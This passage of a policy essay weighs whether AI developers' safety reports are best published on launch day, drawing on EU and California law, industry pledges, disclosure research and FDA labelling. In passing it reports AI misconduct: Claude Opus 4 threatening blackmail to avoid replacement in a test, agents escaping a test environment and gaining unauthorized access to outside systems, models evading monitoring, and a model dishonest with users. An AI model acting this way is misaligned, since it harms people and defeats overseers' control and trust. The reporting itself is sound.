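The public is entitled to much less. Measure 10.2 requires a signatory to publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must include a high-level description of the results and safeguards, but the company can remove commercially sensitive material and anything whose publication would weaken its protections. The company need not publish a summary if the model meets the Code's criteria for being at least as safe as a model already assessed. The measure sets no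 publication date.

California's approach is almost the reverse. The developer must publish a summary on release day but doesn't have to send the state a fuller version. Large developers do send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models. Companies generally publish their cards online for everyone, so Europeans looking for safety information on launch day may benefit more from California's law than from the EU's.

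### Enforcement in Europe

The AI Office could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order a company to reduce risks and impose fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so the largest developers risk far larger penalties for a violation in Europe than in California. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

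The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

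By October, the EU AI Office had questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic about a model that gained access to three outside organizations without permission, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews article, adds that the office had judged the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The OpenAI agent, for example, escaped from a test environment, and a rule that takes effect when a model reaches the market is a poor fit for harm that occurs during testing.

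In late November, the Commission asked both companies for further information, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, the problem OpenAI had acknowledged in Astra's card.

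In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, several civil society groups urged EU leaders to follow the Commission's information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding rules depend on what developers declare about themselves, and called for the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. The same criticism applies to the interim report, because the AI Office can insist on a justification on release day but has little basis for rejecting one without access to the model or the data.

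### The White House and Seoul pledges

Before these laws, companies were bound only by their own promises. In July 2023, seven of them, including Google and OpenAI, promised the White House they would publish reports on all significant new models they released to the public. The pledge ties each report to a release but sets no deadline.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to them, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. In the text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promise to "publicly report" their models' or systems' capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses. They also promise "public transparency" about how they assess and manage severe risks, unless publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate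 to the benefit. They should still share more detailed information that they can't publish with trusted parties such as their home governments.

Neither promise has a deadline. Even so, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter in August 2025 accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The public could use the model for about three weeks before Google published the first model card.

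Google's best defence is that the commitments set no deadline for reports on individual models. The companies could have set one, as they did for their safety frameworks, which they had to publish by the next summit, in France. A company that publishes a model report three weeks after release has still reported publicly. Calling Gemini 2.5 Pro a preview adds little to this defence, since the commitments apply to models that companies develop as well as those they deploy.

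The lawmakers' side can reply that people expect such a report at release, because a statement of what a model should and shouldn't be used for is most useful when people begin to use it. The companies also promised to assess risks before deploying a model and to be open about how they did so. Once an assessment exists, publishing at least its main results shouldn't take weeks. If no assessment exists at release, the company has broken its separate promise to complete one before deployment.

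Google's defence holds on the wording alone, because the Seoul text set no deadline. It is much weaker as an account of what the public could reasonably expect, particularly from a company promoting the model as its most capable yet. It would also be harder to make today, because the signatories promised to follow "current best practices" and publication on release day is now much more common than in early 2025. But the Seoul text has no penalty and no designated judge of disputed clauses, so a company that reads its promise narrowly risks only its reputation.

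## Who reads the document, and how fast does attention fade?

Journalists react to a launch document within hours, and most of the public probably learns about it only from their stories. Customers and software developers usually have a few days to read it, outside researchers need weeks, and regulators and courts may return to it months or years later. Studies of company filings suggest that few people open long disclosures, and that readers can overlook an important change for months.

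| Reader | Time available | What they decide | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists and the public | Hours | Whether there is news, and whether to worry | The main findings, with the conditions of each test |
| Customers and developers | Days | Whether to use the model, and for what | Known weaknesses and changes from the previous version |
| Outside researchers | Weeks | Whether the developer's conclusions hold up | Methods, settings and the exact version tested |
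| Regulators and courts | Months or years | Whether the developer broke a rule or misled anyone | What the developer had published on a given date, and its evidence |

About five months after Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, British lawmakers complained that Google had published its model card late. A dated change log is more useful than a good summary to people who read the document that long after launch, because developers may have revised it several times by then.

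Some customers could be using a new model before they know there is a card to read. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an update on 6 August, appeared on the day the company began giving ChatGPT's free users a new default model.

### The blackmail test in the Claude Opus 4 card

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, and one test in its 120-page system card quickly became news. Anthropic had placed the model in a fictional company and given it emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. According to the passage Willison quoted from the card, Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

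The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing the model's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values.

Fortune published *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) by 11:15 the next morning. Readers could not tell from the headline that the engineer and the affair were fictional, but the article explained this and added that the testers had prompted the model to think about the long term. PC Gamer put the 84% figure in its headline and told readers further down that it "requires context". IBTimes UK's headline, *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test*, did identify the event as a test, and the article mentioned that the model had no ethical alternatives, presumably meaning no ethical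 way to avoid replacement.

The basic facts in these articles were correct, but two of the three headlines left out the conditions needed to understand them. The 84% is a share of runs in one scenario that Anthropic constructed. It doesn't measure how often the model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

The headlines also made the behaviour look peculiar to Claude. Willison reported in *Agentic Misalignment* that Anthropic later tested 16 models and emphasized that the problem was not unique to its own. Anyone who had read only the launch coverage would have missed that.

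Fortune's summary also included a second, much less striking finding that was arguably more useful to customers. Early versions of Opus 4 had complied with dangerous requests when a harmful system prompt told them to. Anthropic said it had since reduced the problem. Companies that build products on a model write their own system prompts, so the finding concerned them directly.

### Teenagers and the October 2026 GPT-6 card

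In the second case, the news story came from an outside test. On 7 October, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for updated versions of two models that has a separate section on users under 18. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, dated the same day, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. It came from the Youth AI Safety Institute, which belongs to the child-safety group Common Sense Media. Bonifacic (2026) covered the group's verdict the next day in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

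A month earlier, OpenAI had been more positive, writing in its summary of the GPT-6 Astra card that Astra applied age-appropriate limits "more consistently" than its predecessor. The results behind that statement start on page 10 of the card, which is more than 70 pages long.

Both assessments could be correct, because OpenAI and the institute tested different things. OpenAI scored the model's responses against its stricter rules for minors on subjects such as sexual content, eating disorders and emotional reliance. The institute tested the whole product with more than 4,000 prompts, some before and some after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. It found that ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but some other protections had worsened in the new teen mode.

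The institute's most serious finding was that parents received no alerts when its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. A model can respond well in such a conversation even if the software that should notify a parent fails. OpenAI acknowledged in its August card that its safeguards for minors include protections outside the model, so good scores for the model alone cannot show that a teenager is safe using the product.

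The institute published 50 days after OpenAI announced the teen product. By then OpenAI was releasing new versions of its models, so the institute had presumably tested older ones. The new models might give better answers but would not necessarily fix the alerts.

OpenAI's own results are also hard to follow over time. In August, two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol were in use at once, and OpenAI distinguished them in the card only by month of release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reported that the company had also added evaluations for users under 18. A journalist asking whether ChatGPT had become safer for teenagers between July and October would first have to check that the scores came from the same test and the right version.

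### How many people open an annual report?

Finance researchers measure attention to disclosures by counting downloads and tracking how quickly share prices respond. Loughran and McDonald (2017), in *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, examined requests between 2003 and 2012 to EDGAR, the US securities regulator's website for company filings. Investors requested the average listed company's annual report only 28.4 times on the day of filing and the day after. The median company received nine requests on the first day, according to a passage quoted by Advisor Perspectives (2018). Companies without publicly traded shares received almost as many requests as those with them.

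A small group does much of the reading. Drake, Roulstone and Thornock (2015), in *The Determinants and Consequences of Information Acquisition via EDGAR*, tracked all traffic on the SEC's filing site from 2008 to 2011. The average user visited very few times a quarter, while a few people came almost daily and opened many filings.

These counts exclude anyone who read the reports elsewhere. Li and Sun note in *Information Acquisition and Expected Returns* that investors also use companies' own websites, Yahoo Finance and Bloomberg. The averages also include many obscure companies, and a card from OpenAI or Anthropic surely has far more than 28 readers. The finding most likely to apply to AI is that a few habitual readers do most of the reading and everyone else depends on them.

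### Does bad news disappear on a Friday?

The best-known study of timing is by DellaVigna and Pollet (2009), in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*. They took 143,583 earnings announcements by US companies from January 1995 to June 2006, of which 8,166 came on a Friday. For each one they calculated the surprise as

s = (e − f) / P

where e is the announced earnings per share, f is the median analyst forecast and P is the share price a few days earlier. They then compared the share prices of companies with the best and worst surprises. If investors absorb news immediately, the two groups should move apart at once. If many investors are distracted, part of the movement should come later.

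The immediate response to Friday announcements was 15% weaker than on other days, the delayed response was 70% stronger, and trading volume was 8% lower. About 60% of the total response to Friday news came late, compared with 40% on other weekdays. In DellaVigna and Pollet's model, those percentages are the minimum shares of investors who missed the news at first.

Other researchers doubt that Friday itself is the cause. In *Are Friday Announcements Special?*, Vedrashko (2016) describes a study he did with Roni Michaely and Amir Rubin of five kinds of company announcement. Companies that had ever announced on a Friday drew a weaker response on every weekday. Among those companies, announcing on a Friday made no difference to the response.

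The dispute is not fully settled for earnings. Chapple, Duong and Truong (2021), in *Are Friday announcements special in a continuous disclosure environment?*, write that the correction removes the American Friday effect for every kind of announcement except earnings. They found no Friday effect in Australia, which has a continuous disclosure regime. Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016), in *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news*, narrow the American effect to Friday evenings, when companies announce their worst earnings news and the delayed price response is largest.

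Ed deHaan and two colleagues measured attention more directly, using more than 120,000 earnings announcements from 2000 to 2011 (Simmons, 2014, *Ed deHaan*). They counted news articles, downloads and Google searches, and timed how soon analysts revised their forecasts. Attention was lower for announcements made after trading hours or on days when many companies reported at once, but not for those made on Fridays.

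Safety news released on a Friday may still get less attention. Marginal Revolution's *Release Bad News on a Friday* (2019) quotes a study of regulators' warnings about drug side effects. People shared Friday warnings 34% less on social media, and 23% to 66% fewer news articles mentioned them. Drug warnings are more like AI safety documents than share prices are, although the warnings that regulators issue on Fridays may differ from those they issue on other days.

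For AI releases, crowding is probably a bigger problem than the day of the week. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra both came out on a Thursday, and OpenAI published its October card on a Wednesday. But Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out in *Model cards...collect 'em all?* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models in the same week in September 2026, so anyone who wanted to read Astra's card carefully that week had several others to read too.

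### Changes that investors overlooked

Readers can also miss what is new in a document. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) compared US companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with each company's reports from a year earlier. They scored each pair of texts on four measures of similarity. On one measure, which gives identical texts a score of 1, "We expect demand to increase" scores 0.91 against the same sentence with "worldwide" added, but only 0.40 against "We expect weakness in sales".

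They then calculated the returns from buying shares in companies whose reports had changed least and betting against those whose reports had changed most. This strategy earned 0.34 to 0.58 percentage points a month more than standard measures of risk would predict. The figure in the paper's abstract, 1.88 points a month, is for changes in the section on risk factors. Share prices showed no significant reaction when the reports came out, but moved over the following months as the news behind the new wording emerged.

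Cohen and colleagues give the example of Baxter, a medical products company. In its annual report of February 2010, Baxter warned of "substantial additional charges" over its Colleague infusion pump, up from "additional charges", and mentioned the pump almost three times as often as the year before. The share price barely moved for two months. Then the New York Times reported that regulators were tightening the rules on such pumps and, ten days later, that Baxter was recalling its own. The shares fell by more than 20% in about two weeks.

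*Lazy Prices* also found that the effect was weaker when more of the people who downloaded a report had also downloaded the previous year's, presumably to compare them. Investors also noticed changes more easily when companies pointed them out with phrases such as "compared to last year".

*Attentive Options Traders* (2026) disputes that the whole market was inattentive. When the wording of a company's report changed more, investors paid relatively more for options that protect against a fall in its share price, which suggests that some traders had read and understood the reports. On this account, share prices lagged because obstacles kept investors from trading on the information. Cohen and colleagues had argued against that explanation, partly because the companies whose reports changed most were fairly large and their shares were relatively cheap to bet against. Both papers agree that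 the information was public and that share prices took months to reflect it.

This research applies only partly to AI. An investor who notices what others have missed can profit by trading on it, which helps correct the price. Someone who spots a worrying result deep in a system card has no comparable reward, so there is less reason to expect that others will eventually notice it. Developers also replace AI models quickly, so if a finding goes unnoticed for three months, the model it concerns may already have been replaced.

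### How a disclosed finding stays hidden

To make AI safety documents easier to compare, Campsie and colleagues at the newsletter Free Systems collected about 476,000 words across 22 model and system cards, along with supporting pages, and tried to fit the most useful parts of each onto something the size of a Pokémon card. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words. At 250 words a minute, a card of that length takes about two hours to read, and the whole collection takes almost 32. The average annual report in *Lazy Prices* was longer, at 44,430 words, but its readers had a year before the next one.

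In a document of that length, a finding's position affects who sees it. The UK AI Security Institute's worrying results for Astra start on page 41, according to the contents list of OpenAI's card, so someone who read the summary and the first 40 pages would miss them.

Even a reader who finds the right page may not know whether a number is bad. Campsie and colleagues found that developers often run different tests. When two developers use the same benchmark, they may give the model different tools, choose different tasks or allow it different amounts of reasoning. Models also score so close to the maximum on many familiar benchmarks that small differences mean little. Developers can replace these with harder tests, but then readers can't compare the results with those of earlier models. A decline in safety can therefore be hard to see even if the developer publishes every score.

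Many people rely on specialists to do this reading for them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, reviews the major cards at length. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, and Mowshowitz published his review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), four days later. In it, he says he concentrates on what is new and important. He writes that a card has to contain a lot of material in case something goes wrong, but that he tries to skip whatever looks "exactly the way you would expect".

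That is a sensible way to read a long card, and someone who knows the earlier cards can more easily notice a change. But if each model is only slightly harder to monitor than the last, the decline can look normal at every step. Mowshowitz is alert to this risk. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring in some tests, which he had expected but still found alarming. Most of its alignment scores were similar to the previous model's, and he took this as a sign that OpenAI was losing ground, because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time. He also gave the UK AI Security Institute's findings their own heading, while OpenAI's card had them in subsection 4.1.7.1.

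## Does a launch deadline make the analysis worse?

Haste probably makes safety analysis worse, but most of the haste comes from the release date, which a later deadline for the report wouldn't change. Extra weeks after launch help mainly with slow experiments and with tests on the exact version that users received, but a report published later may lose most of its readers.

### The case for a grace period

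In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its pledges over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices closely, partly took Google's side. He would prefer companies to publish safety reports within a month of release instead of by release day, because he expected a launch-day deadline to make them rush their evaluations and force their safety staff to prioritize poorly.

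SB 53 has since given more reason to worry that writing the launch document will take priority over other safety work. Just before a release, the same few people may be repairing a safeguard, advising on whether to release the model, and writing the document. The law sets a deadline only for the document, so they may put it first when time runs short.

Stein-Perlman also thinks most of the risk comes from a developer's own use of a model, which starts before launch and which outsiders rarely see. Events in 2026 support him. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on an internal test, and OpenAI responded with controls on internal work. It now encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the versions of the model saved during training. It also runs alignment tests that can block internal use, and limits access for an initial period before letting more staff use an Astra model as a coding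 agent.

But if the danger begins before launch, a report published a month after launch is even later than one published on launch day. Stein-Perlman's point better supports publishing a document before launch, such as the notice about Astra's hacking ability that OpenAI published 27 days before the release.

His critics replied that a late report suggests late testing. Google had promised to assess its models before deploying them, and when weeks passed without a report, people wondered whether it had. Google later said that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute only after the release. It may still have tested the model thoroughly itself. But if every developer had a grace period, outsiders would lose this warning sign, because developers could publish on day 30 whether or not they had tested in time.

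They also argued that outsiders have leverage at launch, when a company wants customers and press coverage and anyone can see whether it has kept its word. More openness about internal use might be better, but outsiders can't easily tell when internal use begins. If Google could ignore a pledge without consequences, other companies would learn that they could too.

As a compromise, one participant in the debate suggested that a company that doesn't want to publish on release day could announce its own deadline in advance, for example two months after release. Outsiders could then check whether the company had kept its promise, which they couldn't do with Google's because it had no date.

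### How much time do testers get?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had spent six months on GPT-4 but got only days with o3. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week.

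OpenAI seems to have skipped some slow tests on its newest models. In one kind of test, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model, training it further on specialist material, to see how dangerous a determined user could make it. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had committed to such tests but had run them only on older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but not for any newer model.

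OpenAI answered that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation plausibly makes testing with exam questions more efficient, but discovering something nobody expected is harder to automate. A person familiar with the GPT-4 tests said the tests had revealed dangerous capabilities two months in, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. Later testers could start from what was learned in those tests, but a new kind of danger might again take months to find.

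Windows Central also cites a 2024 report that OpenAI sent invitations to GPT-4o's launch party before the safety team had run its tests. If these anonymous accounts are right, OpenAI rushed the testing of both GPT-4o and o3, and the long wait for the GPT-4o system card did not improve the tests that should have informed the release.

By 2026, outside testers were getting only slightly more time than before. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) surveyed what developers and evaluators had published about their arrangements in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Some recent evaluators had more time or could read a model's chain of thought, but evaluators still generally had days rather than weeks, including about a week each for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks,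 as appropriate for most evaluations.

Charnock and colleagues argue that testers given one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses, using existing tools. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat a run that failed. A hurried tester may therefore miss a dangerous ability or overestimate one. Apollo Research had only three days with Astra.

More time would not give outside evaluators more access. They can often only send a model questions and read its answers, and they often can't verify what the developer tells them. OpenAI assured METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but METR could not have checked this itself even with an extra month.

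### The checkpoint problem

Testers who start early may be testing a different model from the one released, because developers often keep training until shortly before release. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tested checkpoints that it then developed further. A former technical employee called this bad practice, and OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

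Outsiders can't easily judge whether a tested model was "nearly identical" to the released one, and late changes can matter a lot. Anthropic said it made Claude Opus 4 less willing to obey harmful system prompts before release, so a test of an early version would have made the released model look worse than it was. An early test will also make a model look safer than it is if later training makes the model more capable.

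Charnock and colleagues point out that longer testing periods make this mismatch more likely, because a model can change significantly during the 20 business days before its release. Before launch, evaluators therefore face a trade-off between testing for longer and testing the version that will be released. After launch they can do both, if the developer keeps the released version available to them. This is a stronger reason to allow extra time than the convenience of the developer's staff.

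Suppose an evaluator receives a near-final model five business days before launch and works on it for the full 20 business days. The evaluator finishes 15 business days after launch, when the Code's extension for a late Model Report ends. But the risk assessment must come before release, so only additional checks can wait, and people will be using the model while the evaluator does them.

### OpenAI's pace in 2026

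David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches and helped draft its Preparedness Framework. In October 2026, after resigning, he wrote in The Atlantic that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he believes it needs. The Express Tribune (2026), in *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, reports that he also criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's term for releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. According to *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026), he wants releases to involve "careful, time-consuming planning" and layers of redundancy.

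OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. A spokesperson added that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

Few people are better placed than Robinson to know how OpenAI produces its safety reports, but his criticism concerns the pace of the whole company and doesn't establish that a deadline made any particular report wrong. A grace period would also do little to satisfy him. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blames OpenAI's culture and thinks new rules alone are not enough.

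A grace period might do little to help OpenAI's staff, because they would have just as many reports to write and no more working hours to write them. The company published at least six cards between 26 June and 17 November 2026, an average of one every 29 days. If each full report were due a month after release, staff would often be finishing the report on one model while deciding whether to launch the next.

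Deadline pressure may increase. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's AI agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. Laboratory experiments and outside reviews are unlikely to speed up as much.

OpenAI could point to a recent example of holding back a model. On 28 September 2026, five days before Robinson's essay, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to external tools even when that might be unsafe.

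Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, notes that OpenAI had earlier described the model as state of the art in several kinds of work, including cybersecurity. OpenAI announced the cancellation one day before its annual developer conference, according to CNA's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI was therefore willing to miss a launch date even when it was awkward. The delay was probably not very long, since OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 card 50 days later.

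This is good evidence that tests at OpenAI can stop a launch, but it is little help in judging how thorough the tests were for the models that OpenAI did release. Reporting duties that begin at launch also don't cover models that are never launched. Under SB 53, a developer doesn't have to publish a report on such a model, even if staff have used it and it has failed safety tests. Reporters asked why GPT-6.1 Astra failed, and the public found out because OpenAI chose to answer.

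### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The closest natural experiment comes from medicine. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected large fees from drug companies in exchange for reviewing their applications quickly. Congress shortened the standard review deadline to 10 months in 1997 and kept a six-month deadline for priority applications, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). The FDA promises to decide on 90% of applications by the deadline, though it doesn't have to approve them.

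Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the effect of these deadlines in a 2008 paper in the New England Journal of Medicine. They used approval times for every "new molecular entity", roughly a drug with a new active ingredient, that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. Because the data began decades before the deadlines, they could compare the timing of approvals before and after the deadlines were introduced. They found that approvals began to cluster just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved in those periods were more likely to have safety problems once they were on the market.

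The FDA disputed the study because the agency's database of approval times differed from Carpenter's, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The objection was serious because an error in a date can move a drug from one side of a deadline to the other. Janet Woodcock, who directed the agency's drug evaluation, also denied that deadlines affected safety and said the FDA would not approve a drug before it was ready.

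The link between deadlines and safety problems remained after Carpenter's team corrected its figures, KFF Health News reported that July in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety*. A recent review of research on the agency, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, still calls the connection only a "potential link".

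That caution is reasonable, because reviewers may approve the straightforward drugs early and spend all the available time on the doubtful ones. Late approvals would then be riskier even if nobody hurried. This can't easily explain why approvals started to cluster when the deadlines were introduced, but it could explain part of the difference in safety.

For AI, the study is more relevant to release dates than to reports. The FDA's deadline hurries a decision about whether people may use a product, and a developer makes the same kind of decision when it releases a model. Unlike the FDA, the developer sets the date and can move it. If deadlines do cause bad approvals, the developer can address the cause by postponing a doubtful launch. Postponing only the report would just give it more time to describe a decision it has already made.

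According to Psychiatric Times, Carpenter and his colleagues wanted the FDA to rely more on staffing and less on deadlines. They argued that this would keep reviews just as efficient without the added risk. An AI developer can do the same by hiring more testers, or by paying outside testers to prepare their methods before the final model exists.

### What three weeks cost in readers

How much accuracy would a developer have to gain to justify publishing late? The calculation below is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how quickly readers lose interest in AI safety documents. It assumes that readership halves every week, so that after t weeks

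R(t) = R(0) × (1/2)^t

where R(0) is the rate on launch day. A report that comes out three weeks late meets one-eighth of the launch-day rate. If interest keeps falling at the same speed, it also gets one-eighth of the total readership it would have had. With Stein-Perlman's full month, the share is about one-twentieth.

Suppose first that the only goal is for as many readers as possible to reach the right conclusion about a model. The late report would then have to be right eight times as often as the launch version just to do equally well. No report can be right more than 100% of the time, so waiting could be better only if the launch version were right less than one time in eight.

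That undervalues the late report, because a wrong conclusion can be worse than none. If each correctly informed reader counts as +1 and each misled reader as −c, a report that is right with probability p is worth p − c(1 − p) per reader. The break-even points below assume that the late report is right 95% of the time.

| Harm from misleading one reader (c) | Waiting is better if the launch version is right less than |
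|---|---|
| 0 | 12% of the time |
| 1 (as bad as informing one reader is good) | 56% |
| 3 (three times as bad) | 78% |

In the last row, an improvement from 77% to 95% justifies losing seven of every eight readers. A false assurance that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon might do as much harm as that row assumes, or more. An error in a coding score usually would not, so a developer has little reason to hold back a whole report because one dangerous question is still open.

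The developer can also publish on launch day and correct the document later, as OpenAI did with Astra. Six days after release, OpenAI removed a chart about how often models reason about being graded, to reduce confusion. It corrected the health scores on day 19. If readership had halved weekly, about 85% of readers would have seen the document before that correction. Even so, publishing first is better than waiting if the first version does more good than harm. In the example, this means the first version has to be right more than 50% of the time if c is 1, and more than 75% if c is 3.

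The model probably overstates the downside of waiting, because a late report can still get news coverage. The Youth AI Safety Institute's rating of ChatGPT for teenagers was covered 50 days after OpenAI announced the product.

The calculation is different for regulators because their attention need not fade. The EU's AI Office receives the Model Report directly and can read it as carefully in the third week as on the first day. The factor of one-eighth becomes 1, and as far as readership is concerned, even a small gain in accuracy justifies the wait. A regulator may also rely on the report for months, so errors would do more harm. But waiting prevents the regulator from acting on the evidence during the first three weeks of public use. A developer can reduce that loss by first sending the results that might justify stopping the release and leaving the rest for the full report.

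## How does drug regulation divide what must be known at approval from what may come later?

Before a drug company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must complete its main trials, give the FDA the full results and finish the label. Evidence about rare and long-term harms may come later. The FDA sets dates for much of that work, and companies often miss them.

### Before the first sale

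Under the U.S. Code, nobody may put a new drug on the interstate market until the FDA has approved an application for it. The application must include full reports of the studies into whether the drug is safe and works, a description of how the company makes it, and the proposed label. FDA staff can therefore check the proposed label against the data before the drug reaches the market.

A company can also ask to meet with the FDA before the main trials to agree on the design and size of those that will support its main claim of effectiveness. Once the agreement is in writing and testing has begun, it can be changed only if the company consents in writing or an FDA director finds that a substantial scientific issue has come up since. This makes it hard for either side to change the standard after seeing the results.

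After approval, the FDA publishes its own reviewers' assessments, including a summary review for people who don't need the whole file. Doctors can compare the company's label with the FDA's reasoning. Nobody publishes an equivalent for AI models. The EU's AI Office receives each developer's Model Report, but any public summary comes from the developer.

### What goes in the label

A prescription drug's label is a long document for doctors. eCFR's *Requirements on content and format of labeling*, the current federal rule, sets the label's headings and their order. A short summary called Highlights comes first, then a table of contents, then the full prescribing information in 17 numbered sections. Drug interactions are always in section 7. If a company leaves out a section that doesn't apply, it must note the omission in the table of contents.

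The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) requires Highlights to begin with a notice that it does "not include all the information needed" to use the drug safely and effectively. Highlights must still cover the most clinically significant warnings, and each reference to the full text needs a section number. A drug company can't leave its worst finding out of the summary, whereas OpenAI could leave the UK AI Security Institute's results out of the seven points at the front of the Astra card.

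The FDA can require a boxed warning for a drug's most serious risks, particularly those that may lead to death or serious injury. The full warning opens the prescribing information, and a version of no more than 20 lines appears in the Highlights section. The evidence normally comes from patients, but serious toxicity in animals can be enough if there are no clinical data.

Highlights also lists recent major changes. When a company makes a substantive change to the boxed warning, approved uses, dosage, contraindications or warnings, it must list the changed section there with the month and year, and keep it listed for at least a year. A doctor who already knows a drug can find the important changes in a few lines. Investors, by contrast, took months to notice new wording in annual reports, partly because few companies pointed it out.

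The section on side effects lists those seen in trials separately from those that doctors and patients report after approval. For side effects seen in trials, the company normally gives the rate among patients who took the drug and the rate among those who took a placebo or another treatment, along with how many people took the drug and for how long. Reports made after approval can reveal a problem but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported.

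Different statements also need different amounts of proof:

- A contraindication, meaning a situation in which doctors should not use the drug, must rest on a known hazard. If there are none, the company writes "None".
- A warning needs less. The company must add one as soon as there is "reasonable evidence" that the drug causes a significant harm, even if nobody has proved it.
- A claim that one drug is safer than another needs more, generally well-controlled studies.
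- In the section on pregnancy, the company must say so if it has no human data.

OpenAI's comparison of how often Astra and its predecessor resisted jailbreaks would probably fail the standard for comparative claims, because OpenAI had generated the attacks to defeat older models. OpenAI's statement that further laboratory studies might change Astra's biology rating is closer to what a drug company must write about a gap in its data.

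### How much launch labels miss

Nicholas Downing and colleagues measured how often significant new risks emerge after approval. They followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. The follow-up ended in February 2017 and lasted a median of 11.7 years. According to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017), they found 123 safety events: 61 boxed warnings, 59 FDA safety communications and three withdrawals from the market. These affected 32% of the drugs, and the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

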